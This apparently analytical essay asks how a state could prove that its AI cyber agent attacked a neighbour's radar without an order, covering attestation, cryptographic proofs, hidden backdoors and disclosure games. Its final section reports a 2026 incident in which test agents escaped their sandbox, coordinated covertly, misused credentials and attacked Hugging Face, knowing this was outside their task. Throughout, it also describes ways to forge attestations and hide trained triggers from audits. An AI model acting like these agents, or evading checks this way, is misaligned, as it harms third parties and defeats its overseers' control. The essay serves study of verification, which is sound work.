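A measurement taken at start-up doesn't show whether A's technicians altered the program in memory later. A protected enclave, or trusted execution environment, is meant to prevent such changes. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps out all other software on the machine, including the owner's. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data.

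Nvidia has added enclaves to its AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using them to confirm that the model a state submits for testing is the same one it deploys. Without this check, A could give B's experts a less aggressive agent to examine.

An enclave's report can also include a short piece of data chosen by the software inside. A could use this to tie the agent, its instructions and its actions to one time. Suppose a witness sends the enclave a random number at 03:11 and by 03:13 has received a signed report containing the number, the measurement, the root of the log of inputs, and a hash of everything the agent had sent out. The report must have been made between those times, because nobody knew the number before 03:11 and the witness had the report by 03:13.

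Attestation would also give B better evidence that the input lock, which refuses unlogged instructions, was switched on. So far B has had only A's word for this. If the lock is part of the measured software and B's experts have read its code, the attestation report shows that it was running.

### When the suspect owns the chip

All this assumes that the enclave works. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, users have to trust that AMD left no back door in the chip, keeps its root keys safe and has no exploitable flaws in the firmware of its security processor. The design's guarantees do not cover attacks by somebody who has physical possession of the machine, as A does of its own servers.

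Such attacks have become practical. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extracted secrets from enclaves. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that one brief visit to a server was enough to undermine its enclaves, using a device built from $159 of parts. On Intel's enclaves, they could forge the attestation so that a program with a back door passed as the trusted one.

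AMD's enclaves have had similar vulnerabilities. An attack called Mior can forge attestation reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys on one generation of AMD server chips.

*TEE Anchor* points out that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, because an attacker has to install something on the machine. That helps a bank that rents servers from a cloud company, but it doesn't help B, because A's guards would give A's own engineers access to the machines.

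A genuine attestation might come from a different machine than the one that carried out the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that a widely used protocol checks the software but not which server is running it. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from passing on a genuine report from another machine. A could therefore run a well-behaved agent in an enclave as a decoy and attack from another machine. B might notice that the enclave's outputs did not include the command that reached its radar, so A would need the decoy to send the same command.

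In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and found that commercial technology already supported fifteen. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the system itself.

Attestation still limits when A can cheat. If A extracts a chip's key a week after the attack, it cannot change a report that a witness received at 03:13. A would have to compromise the server before the attack, and only a government that planned the attack, or at least planned to deny one, would have reason to do that.

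### Recomputing the output

B could rely less on A's chips if it had the model and could replay the log on its own computers to check whether the output was the same.

Unfortunately, the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers in long calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps, which varies between chips and with how busy the server is. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the output can differ between types of GPU, the processors that run most AI models, even with the same input and random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices). In one experiment reported in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 runs of the same request produced 80 different outputs.

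Their own method allows for small differences. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. If B knows the seed, it can generate the same random numbers:

| Possible next word | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
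| trace | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| block | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| disable | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

B expects "trace". If A's record has "block", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it has "disable", the gap is 4.3, and B should suspect that A used a different model, different instructions or a different seed. B would average the gaps over many tokens before drawing a conclusion.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers could detect after 300 tokens that a provider had secretly compressed a model to 4-bit numbers. The AUC was above 0.999, which means that, given one honest and one dishonest sample, the test would rate the dishonest one as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different types of GPU.

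A faster version of the test needed only two tokens. It compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which the provider sends with the output. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that such fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A could write the agent's replies by hand, feed them through the model and collect valid fingerprints.

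The seed matters even more for A than for a company. Suppose the agent, given only its harmless instructions, would attack the radar once in 1,000 runs. After ordering the attack, A could rerun the agent on the harmless instructions with new seeds until the agent attacked, then claim to have used that seed on the night. This would take 1,000 attempts on average. To prevent it, a witness would have to supply the seed before the original run, or at least hold a hash of it by then.

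If both sides used the same hardware and carefully controlled software, their outputs might match exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which every honest rerun gives exactly the same output, so a dispute can be settled by simply comparing outputs. But B would still need A's model, which A would be very unlikely to give to a hostile neighbour.

### Proofs that do not need the model

A could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and produce a mathematical proof that those weights turned a given prompt into a given output. B could check the proof without having the weights or trusting A's chips.

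Until recently, this was too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days. In November 2026, Solberg reported in *Sable* that a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds to prove on one GPU and 19 seconds to check on one processor core. At that rate, if A's agent had handled 100,000 tokens in separate requests of this size, A could prove them all in about 38 minutes, which is easily soon enough for B.

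The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, to avoid the rounding problem. This version's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions, so A would have to run the whole-number version on the night. Each of Sable's proofs also reveals a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would together leak secret weights.

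Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which keeps the model's weights hidden, as a way to prove which model wrote a reply, and suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that producing the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU capacity as running the model normally. According to Solberg, each proof checks only one token by default.

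*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) goes further with a design that hides the prompts and works with ordinary AI software. That would suit a cyber command, but if B couldn't see the prompts, it would need some other proof that none of them was an order.

None of these proofs shows that A's agent received a particular prompt on the night of the attack. The same command to the radar could follow from "stop the intruders" or from "disable the radar", so A could produce a proof with the harmless prompt the next morning. B should accept a proof only if the prompt matches a log that a witness had fixed before the attack.

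### When training replaces an order

Suppose the enclave was sound, the weights match the hash that A approved in March, and the logged instructions did lead to the command at 03:12. A could still be guilty if its engineers had trained the agent in January to blind B's radar, because the hash identifies the model that ran but not what they had trained it to do.

Planting such a tendency is easy. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites research in which around 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights. The paper's own experiment trained models to favour a particular person or group in narrow circumstances, and auditing tools with access only to the models' outputs failed to expose them. In earlier work it cites, asking a model directly about its hidden aim never worked under realistic conditions.

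Access to a model's internals helps investigators find what it is hiding. In a 2025 exercise described in *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it and to conceal this. Three of the four teams challenged to find the problem succeeded. *Narrow Secret Loyalty* notes that tools which break down a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts can recover hidden aims. Another 2025 study found that seeing only a model's outputs was not enough when the model deliberately hid its abilities.

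B's task would be harder than the teams' in at least one way. The teams were examining a model that researchers had built for the exercise, whereas B would not know whether there was anything to find. If B's experts discovered a trigger for attacking radars, A's denial would no longer be credible, but a search that found nothing would not rule out a well-hidden trigger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that methods for examining a model's internals cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would all accept.

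A would probably do better to open its training records as well. If a witness had held hashes of the training data, reward rules and software since January, A could not replace any of these after the attack without being caught. B could then look for training exercises involving foreign radars, and rerun parts of the training to check that they led to the model A had declared. If the attack was an accident, B might find evidence of the cause, such as a reward for stopping intruders quickly with no penalty for leaving A's networks. But B could also learn from the records how to build A's cyber weapon, so A would want B to examine them without taking anything away.

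### Equipment that both sides can trust

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement could reveal the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement internally and displays only a green or red light. But the host still fears that the device leaks secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the light.

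Simpler measurements have worked in practice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The warheads were arranged differently in each missile, so inspectors could tell the two apart by the pattern of neutrons they gave off, without learning much about the warheads themselves.

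Governments and researchers have tried several ways to make the equipment easier to trust. Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together, so that each understood every part. Physicists at Princeton built one around a 1970s computer chip, which is simple enough to examine and was made too early for anyone to have sabotaged it for this use. They also proposed a way to compare a warhead with a known genuine one without the detector ever recording the secret design.

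Inspectors can also choose equipment at random. Suppose A builds ten identical devices, and B picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If A has rigged one, B has a nine-in-ten chance of finding it, provided its experts can recognize the change. If A has rigged all ten, B will find nine. A loses no secrets, because the dismantled devices have never been near its weapons.

An equivalent device for A's agent would load the weights, confirm their hash, run B's tests and release only an agreed result, such as the number of times the agent attacked a simulated radar. But an AI chip has billions of transistors, so taking nine chips apart might prove very little. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that rivals will not trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Cankaya treats any chip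 that a state did not make itself as untrustworthy, even after inspection.

Cankaya's system does not require the two sides to trust the same chip. Simple devices on the cables copy the data going in and out of A's AI servers. B receives only signed hashes, and A keeps the originals. If B later challenges an entry, A loads the original into a sealed room of computers, where processors from different makers repeat the check and compare results. Only the agreed answer leaves the room. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device with a similar purpose.

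The system would check random samples, which suits a treaty because a state that cheats often will eventually get caught. A random check would probably miss a single order, but after an attack B would know which minutes of the record to ask for.

A might also blame the equipment. Cankaya notes that a failed hash check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a software error. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ended in a finding of error or malice. Without one, A would be defending its claim that the AI malfunctioned by claiming that the equipment had malfunctioned too.

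### When the tools might be ready

Most of this work is about verifying limits on the development of advanced AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six possible layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices on the cables between them, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The three that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

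Published estimates of how long that will take vary with the task:

| Estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | One type of secure processor that monitors an AI chip | Less than two years to design and test, then installation on existing chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | The vast majority of the methods they reviewed | Years of research before use |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computing in data centres | Not verifiable in 2025, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
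| Harack and colleagues | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | "Very limited" verification in 2025, "limited" after five years |
| Cankaya | Cable taps and sealed checking rooms | A target of weeks or months to install, using existing parts |

The weapons estimate by Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is the closest to A's case. They base it on political as well as technical obstacles, because armed forces will not want rivals inspecting their weapons, and they mainly consider mobile devices such as drones. An agent in a military data centre might be easier to monitor but just as secret.

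Two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, the tools are still not ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) says that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require shutting down chips whose use inspectors could not verify. State A is unlikely to accept such a shutdown for its cyber command.

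These plans might also miss A's agent. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and they deliberately exclude smaller ones. Solberg needed only one GPU to run a model with 32 billion weights and prove what it had written. If A's agent is no larger, A could run it on a single server that inspectors had not counted.

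## Disclosing part of a secret record

The fifth premise of A's argument is that B can check the record without taking A's word for it. A could allow this by handing over the whole record, but a cyber command is unlikely to do that for a hostile neighbour, so B will probably see only the part that A chooses to show.

### Why A would hold back

Even the eight orders that Officer 7 gave on the night would be useful to B's armed forces. B could learn from them that A depends on a particular fuel database, that the agent reports every ten minutes, and that A took six minutes to halt it after the attack. The signatures would help B work out who commands whom.

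The log of the agent's actions would be more sensitive. It might reveal the flaw in the radar's software that the agent exploited, and B could then repair it. It might also reveal every other foreign network the agent had entered. Most of these secrets have nothing to do with who ordered the attack, so an innocent A has almost as much reason to protect them as a guilty one.

### How silence can count as guilt

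Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. If the box has no label, the buyer should expect it to be empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

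In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gets the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, and describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

Suppose B knows that A has a log, and thinks that five kinds of log are equally likely. After reading the log in full, B would put the probability that A gave no order at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on which kind it was. If A refuses to show its log, B has to average over the logs that A might be hiding:

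| Logs that A would hide | B's estimate if A is silent | Logs that A would do better to show |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 50% | 70% and 90% |
| 10%, 30% and 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% and 30% | 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | None |

If A would show its better logs, the other side will take silence as a sign of a worse one. A then has a reason to show middling logs too, and this repeats until only the most incriminating log is worth hiding. Economists call this unravelling. *Not Only What but also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) lists its main conditions: everyone knows that the information exists, the act of disclosing it has no downside, and the other side can verify it.

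Milgrom's version also requires that the buyer be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". For A, that means showing that no order was left out.

### How silence can be ambiguous

Unravelling stops if the evidence might not exist. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold news that competitors could not use. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

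Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the formula for this case, which also works for A's log. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A's recorder failed and A has no log, which A cannot prove. Each of the five logs then has a 10% chance. An A with the 10% or 30% log can now stay silent and pass for a state whose recorder failed. With no log to read, B's estimate would be 50%, so its estimate after silence is:

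(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 30) ÷ (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 41%

If the chance that the recorder failed is only 10%, A does better to show the 30% log than to withhold it, and silence lowers B's estimate to 24%. If the chance is 1%, silence lowers it to 12%.

Silence is also ambiguous if disclosure would harm A. Suppose B is sure that the log exists, but A values keeping its secrets as much as a 20-percentage-point rise in B's estimate. If A had the 30% log, it would stay silent, because showing the log would raise B's estimate by only 10 points, from 20% to 30%. If A had the 50% log, it would show it, because B's estimate would rise by 30 points.

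A state known to keep authorization records can hardly claim to have none. If witnesses hold A's checkpoints from the night of the attack, they can confirm that the recorder was running. A's remaining excuse is that disclosure would do it too much harm. This is often true. Smith notes that companies frequently redact contracts they must file with the American financial regulator, and considers harm from disclosure the more likely reason for silence when managers clearly have the information. But B cannot measure the harm to A, and A has an incentive to exaggerate it.

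A could also show only its most favourable orders. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to consider only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If A shows ten harmless orders out of 1,000, B should be similarly suspicious of the other 990.

Guttman and colleagues model a company that may have two pieces of news. Investors in the model value the company more highly if it reveals a single piece late rather than early, because it is then less likely to be hiding a second, worse one. This suggests that B should not reward A just for disclosing something quickly. But the model assumes that nobody can lie. A late disclosure would give A more time to forge the log, unless witnesses already held the log's checkpoints.

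### Two cases at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice has twice had to decide how to treat military or political papers that a state withheld. The *Corfu Channel case* (1949) arose after two British warships, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, hit mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain said its ships had a right to pass through the channel, while the Albanian government said they had come to intimidate Albania.

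The ships' orders, known as XCU, would have helped to show why the ships were there. Britain's own written case included an Admiralty document that mentioned the orders and said that the ships had made the most of their opportunities to study Albania's defences. The court asked for the orders under Article 49 of its Statute, which allows it to request documents and take formal note of a refusal. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, but its representative offered a description of what the orders said.

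The court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships' actions showed. It found their passage in October lawful but condemned Britain's later operation to sweep the mines without Albania's consent.

The International Court of Justice (1949) was more willing to draw inferences against Albania, which denied knowing about the mines. It let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where any direct proof would be. Three naval experts advised the court that the minelayers must have passed about 500 metres from the shore and stayed in the area for around two hours. A lookout with ordinary binoculars could easily have seen them from part of the coast. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and held it responsible, without deciding who had laid them.

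In the second case, Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. The International Court of Justice (2007) required proof of both the killings and a specific intent to destroy a protected group. The minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, where Yugoslavia's political and military leaders met during the war, were an obvious place to look for evidence of that intent.

In 2003, Serbia had given these minutes to the war crimes tribunal that was trying former president Slobodan Milosevic. According to History News Network's *Court ruled for Serbia in genocide case without seeing full war archive*, Serbia's lawyers cited national security and blacked out many pages in the public version, but the tribunal's own judges and lawyers could read those pages. Lawyers quoted in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* said that Belgrade had also been open about wanting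 to protect its case at the International Court of Justice.

Bosnia asked the International Court to order the release of the full minutes, but the court refused. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, told the Institute for War and Peace Reporting that the court had said it already had enough evidence (IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*). In its judgment, the court noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court could draw its own conclusions from the blacked-out pages, but did not state any. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

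The court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat al-Khasawneh, dissented. He argued that Serbia's refusal should have shifted the burden of proof or allowed the court to draw inferences more freely. IWPR reports that many Bosnians believe the secrecy saved Serbia from a finding of genocide, but the judgment doesn't show whether it did.

Both states gave security reasons for withholding their papers, and the court treated the refusals as ambiguous. B may be less restrained in interpreting a refusal by A, because it has to protect itself and does not have to meet a court's standard of proof. A's case is also more like Serbia's than Britain's. The British ships' behaviour gave the court other evidence, but the attack on B's radar would look much the same whether or not A had ordered it.

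### Committing to every entry in advance

A could use cryptography to commit to the contents of every entry before any dispute, then reveal some entries and prove statements about the rest without showing them. Disclosure would then expose fewer of A's secrets, so a refusal to disclose would look more suspicious.

The hashes in A's log may not keep its orders secret. B could guess an order, such as "Disable B's radar", calculate its hash and see whether it matched one in the log. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation.

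One type is the Pedersen commitment, shown here with very small numbers. To commit to the message 5, A picks a random number, say 7, and multiplies 2 to the 5th power by 3 to the 7th power, which gives 69,984. A then divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 18. A can later reveal the 5 and the 7 for B to check. Until then, B learns nothing about the message, because other messages could also give 18. For example, the message 4 with the random number 3 gives 16 × 27 = 432, which leaves the same remainder.

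With numbers this small, A could cheat by later claiming that its message was 4. Nobody knows a practical way to do this when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. The message would remain hidden even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, which matters for military orders that may need to stay secret for decades.

### A system for secret court orders

The most relevant working example is the system that Frankle, Park and colleagues designed in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018) for American court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders, and companies often cannot legally tell the users. Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies in 2016. That year, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love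 interest.

The system uses a public ledger to which people can add entries but from which nobody can remove them:

1. A judge approves an order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date when the order will stop being secret.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order from a judge.
3. The company checks the order and hands over the data. It posts a commitment to the data and a proof that it supplied only what the order allowed.
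4. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the orders, the requests or the data.
5. When the secrecy period ends, the judge can reveal the order, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

Frankle and colleagues built three kinds of proof. One shows that somebody knows what is inside a commitment and could reveal it. Another shows that two commitments contain the same thing, such as an email address that appears in both an order and the agency's request. The third shows that a commitment matches one of a large group without revealing which one, so an agency does not have to disclose which judge approved its request.

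Each proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make on a computer with 16 processor cores, and was only 287 bytes long. Checking one of the first two kinds took a few milliseconds, and checking a match against a group of 1,000 commitments took about a third of a second. These times would be no obstacle for a cyber command that gives a few dozen orders a night.

The courts can also publish totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google, without revealing any judge's figure. Each judge splits their figure into 12 shares that are meaningless on their own and sends one to each of 12 appeal courts, which calculate the total together. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part took less than 20 seconds. A's cyber command, air force and intelligence service could use the same method to prove how many of their orders in total named the radar, without showing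 one another their files.

The proofs depend on shared keys, and anyone who learned the secret numbers used to create these keys could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions create the keys together, because the keys are safe if at least one of the institutions is honest. A and B could do this before any crisis, and B could then trust the keys because it would know that it had been honest itself.

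An equivalent of the judge is harder to find. Frankle and colleagues trust judges to post a commitment to every order, and they admit that technology alone cannot force anyone to record events truthfully. If an agency and a company conspired, they could post nothing, and nobody would know unless the data later came up in court. In A's case, the officer who gives the orders and everyone who keeps the ledger are suspects. The system therefore still needs something like the input lock, which would stop the agent from obeying any order that A had not committed to.

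Frankle and colleagues suggest extending the system to the secret court that oversees American national security surveillance, as Goldwasser and Park had proposed earlier in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. That would bring the system closer to military use, although the court would still be separate from the agencies it checked.

### Proving that no order named the radar

A would most like to prove that no order between 02:40 and 03:12 named B's radar. Frankle and colleagues did not build such a proof, but their software can in principle handle kinds of statements beyond those they built proofs for.

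Pedersen commitments could let A show B that none of its secret orders names the radar. Suppose A gives each order a flag of 1 if it names the radar and 0 if it does not, and publishes a commitment to each flag. For three orders with flags of 0 and the random numbers 2, 5 and 3, the commitments are 9, 13 and 4. Multiplying them gives 468, which leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 23. A then reveals only the sum of its random numbers, 10. B raises 3 to the 10th power, divides by 23 and also gets a remainder of 8, so the flags add up to 0. If the middle flag had been 1, its commitment would have been 3 and the final remainder 16 instead of 8, and B would have known that an order named the radar.

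A would also have to prove that every flag was either 0 or 1, and that it matched the text of the order.

If a witness held all the commitments before the attack, this proof would show that none of the recorded orders from those 32 minutes contained the radar's name or address. That would rule out the most obvious kind of order but not a more carefully worded one. A stricter test would require every order to name a target from an approved list of A's own machines:

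| Order | Does it name the radar? | Is its target on A's approved list? |
|---|---|---|
| "Disable B's radar" | Yes | No |
| "Disable target 7", with the targets listed elsewhere | No | No |
| "Defend the network by any means" | No | No, because it names no target |
| "Leave the fuel database running", as a code for attacking the radar | No | Yes |

The stricter test exposes the second and third orders, which the search for the radar's name would miss. Frankle and colleagues' proof of a match within a group could be adapted for this test. If the adapted proof were as fast as theirs, A would need about a quarter of an hour to prove that eight orders each matched one of 1,000 approved addresses, and B could check the proofs in under three seconds. But B would also need proof that A had not put the radar on the approved list.

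Neither test detects the code phrase. Both would also miss a standing order from January unless the proof covered every order still in force at 03:12 as well as those given that night.

Even these limited proofs could reveal secrets if B asked for enough of them. Suppose A proves that no order named the radar, and B then asks about B's own power stations, ports and central bank. If A refuses to answer about the ports, B will suspect that A has plans to attack them. A would be wise to agree with B in advance on which questions it would answer, so that B could infer nothing from a refusal to answer others.

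### Choosing who sees the record

A also has to decide whether to open its record to B, to a neutral body or to everyone. B's experts would be the hardest to fool because they know the radar, can compare A's record with B's logs and do not have to trust an intermediary. But A also most wants to hide its methods from them, so it might give B proofs and a few selected orders and withhold the rest of the original record.

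A neutral body could read the originals without passing them on. It could judge what "by any means" meant to A's officers, which no zero-knowledge proof can do. It might also notice that an order about a fuel database was out of place. But B would have to trust the body's judgment, and the body would need experts whom both sides accepted.

Confidentiality can also keep evidence from the court that needs it. The war crimes tribunal could read the blacked-out pages of the Supreme Defence Council minutes, but the court that had to rule on Serbia's responsibility never saw them. A and B would therefore have to agree beforehand on what the neutral body could report, and to whom.

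Public disclosure would reach the other governments that B might ask to impose sanctions. It would also make it hard for A to give different accounts to different people. But A could not take back anything it published, and all its other rivals would read it too. Commitments and proofs are better suited to publication because they reveal little, although most people would have to rely on experts to understand them.

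A could use all three audiences at once by publishing its commitments, giving B the proofs and letting a neutral body read the originals that B selected. B could ask the neutral body to read every order from the night of the attack, and the commitments would prevent A from substituting different orders.

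## OpenAI's records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said it had not intended the attack, and it let outside researchers read many of the agents' records. A would do much the same by opening its log to B.

### From the attack to the admission

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The company had turned off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep each agent in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the other agents and from the internet.

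Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many agents with these tasks looked for a way to cheat. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered how to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The attack grew out of the agents' joint effort to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The agents also misused other people's login credentials.

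OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet; around this time, an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shuts the service down |
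| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had to begin with the evidence on its own systems. According to the broadcaster KQED, it detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". Hugging Face therefore knew that the attacker was an AI agent system, but the owner's name and the agents' instructions were in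 OpenAI's files. B's logs would have the same limits if A had not admitted owning the agent.

The two sides' evidence also pointed to slightly different motives. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said its investigation indicated that the intruders wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring. The difference hardly matters in this case, but B would care a great deal whether an agent had attacked its radar to stop an intruder or to clear a path for aircraft.

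Accounts of how OpenAI found out differ too. OpenAI reported that its own staff detected suspicious activity, contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials and then worked out the connection. California later said in a lawsuit that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. By either account, the attack had been over for about a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A state in that position might honestly deny involvement at first. If it corrected itself a week later, B would have good reason to doubt the new account too.

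### Evidence that nobody ordered the attack

OpenAI told the agents to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face. KQED reports that they were not told to leave the sandbox. This resembles the version of A's night in which Officer 7 sets a legitimate goal and confines the agent to A's own networks. However, OpenAI relied mostly on a technical limit, the sandbox, to contain the agents, and it failed.

The agents' reasoning is more revealing. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI had stored it. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. They report that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part. An agent that OpenAI had told to attack Hugging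 Face would have had little reason to describe the attack as outside its task.

That evidence is better than a log that contains no order, because B could test its explanation of the attack against what the agent did next. But it doesn't cover everything that might have influenced the agents. For example, a model trained to attack radars might write a plausible reason for doing so without mentioning its training.

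The messages between agents also show that much of the planning came from one agent, which acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. A's log might similarly contain the words "disable the radar", written by an agent and not by an officer. B would need to know who or what had entered each instruction, and a name on the entry would not be enough if agents could write under an officer's account.

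OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. A could similarly let a foreign security company compare the agent's logs with traces on A's servers. B would be more likely to trust the company's opinion if A had not chosen the company.

An innocent state's record could contain what looks like an order to attack. Suppose A was running an exercise on the night of the attack, and its log contains a genuine, signed order to disable a simulated version of B's radar. If somebody had connected the exercise to outside networks by mistake, the agent might have attacked the real radar. A would then need to prove that the officer who signed the order meant the simulation, preferably with a plan for the exercise that a witness had held beforehand.

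### Training and missed warnings

OpenAI's records support the fourth premise, that the owner did not build or train the system to attack, less well. There is no evidence that OpenAI rewarded attacks on Hugging Face. But OpenAI reports that agents running on the research model had trained during a period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. They may have learned from this that leaving the sandbox was useful. OpenAI also says that exploiting a task's scoring is a common problem in training and testing, so its engineers may have unintentionally encouraged such behaviour.

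OpenAI's response to warnings before the attack is harder to excuse. Staff had seen agents use the internet without permission in May, and had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test in June. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and admits that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

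These warnings don't amount to an order. They aren't clearly tacit encouragement either, of the kind B would suspect if A's officers kept renewing an agent's permissions after earlier intrusions. OpenAI did respond to the July incident. But the files show that people in the company knew enough to be worried. A would face the same difficulty, because the records that best explained how its agent came to attack without an order would also show what A had failed to do about it.

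### When agents falsify the record

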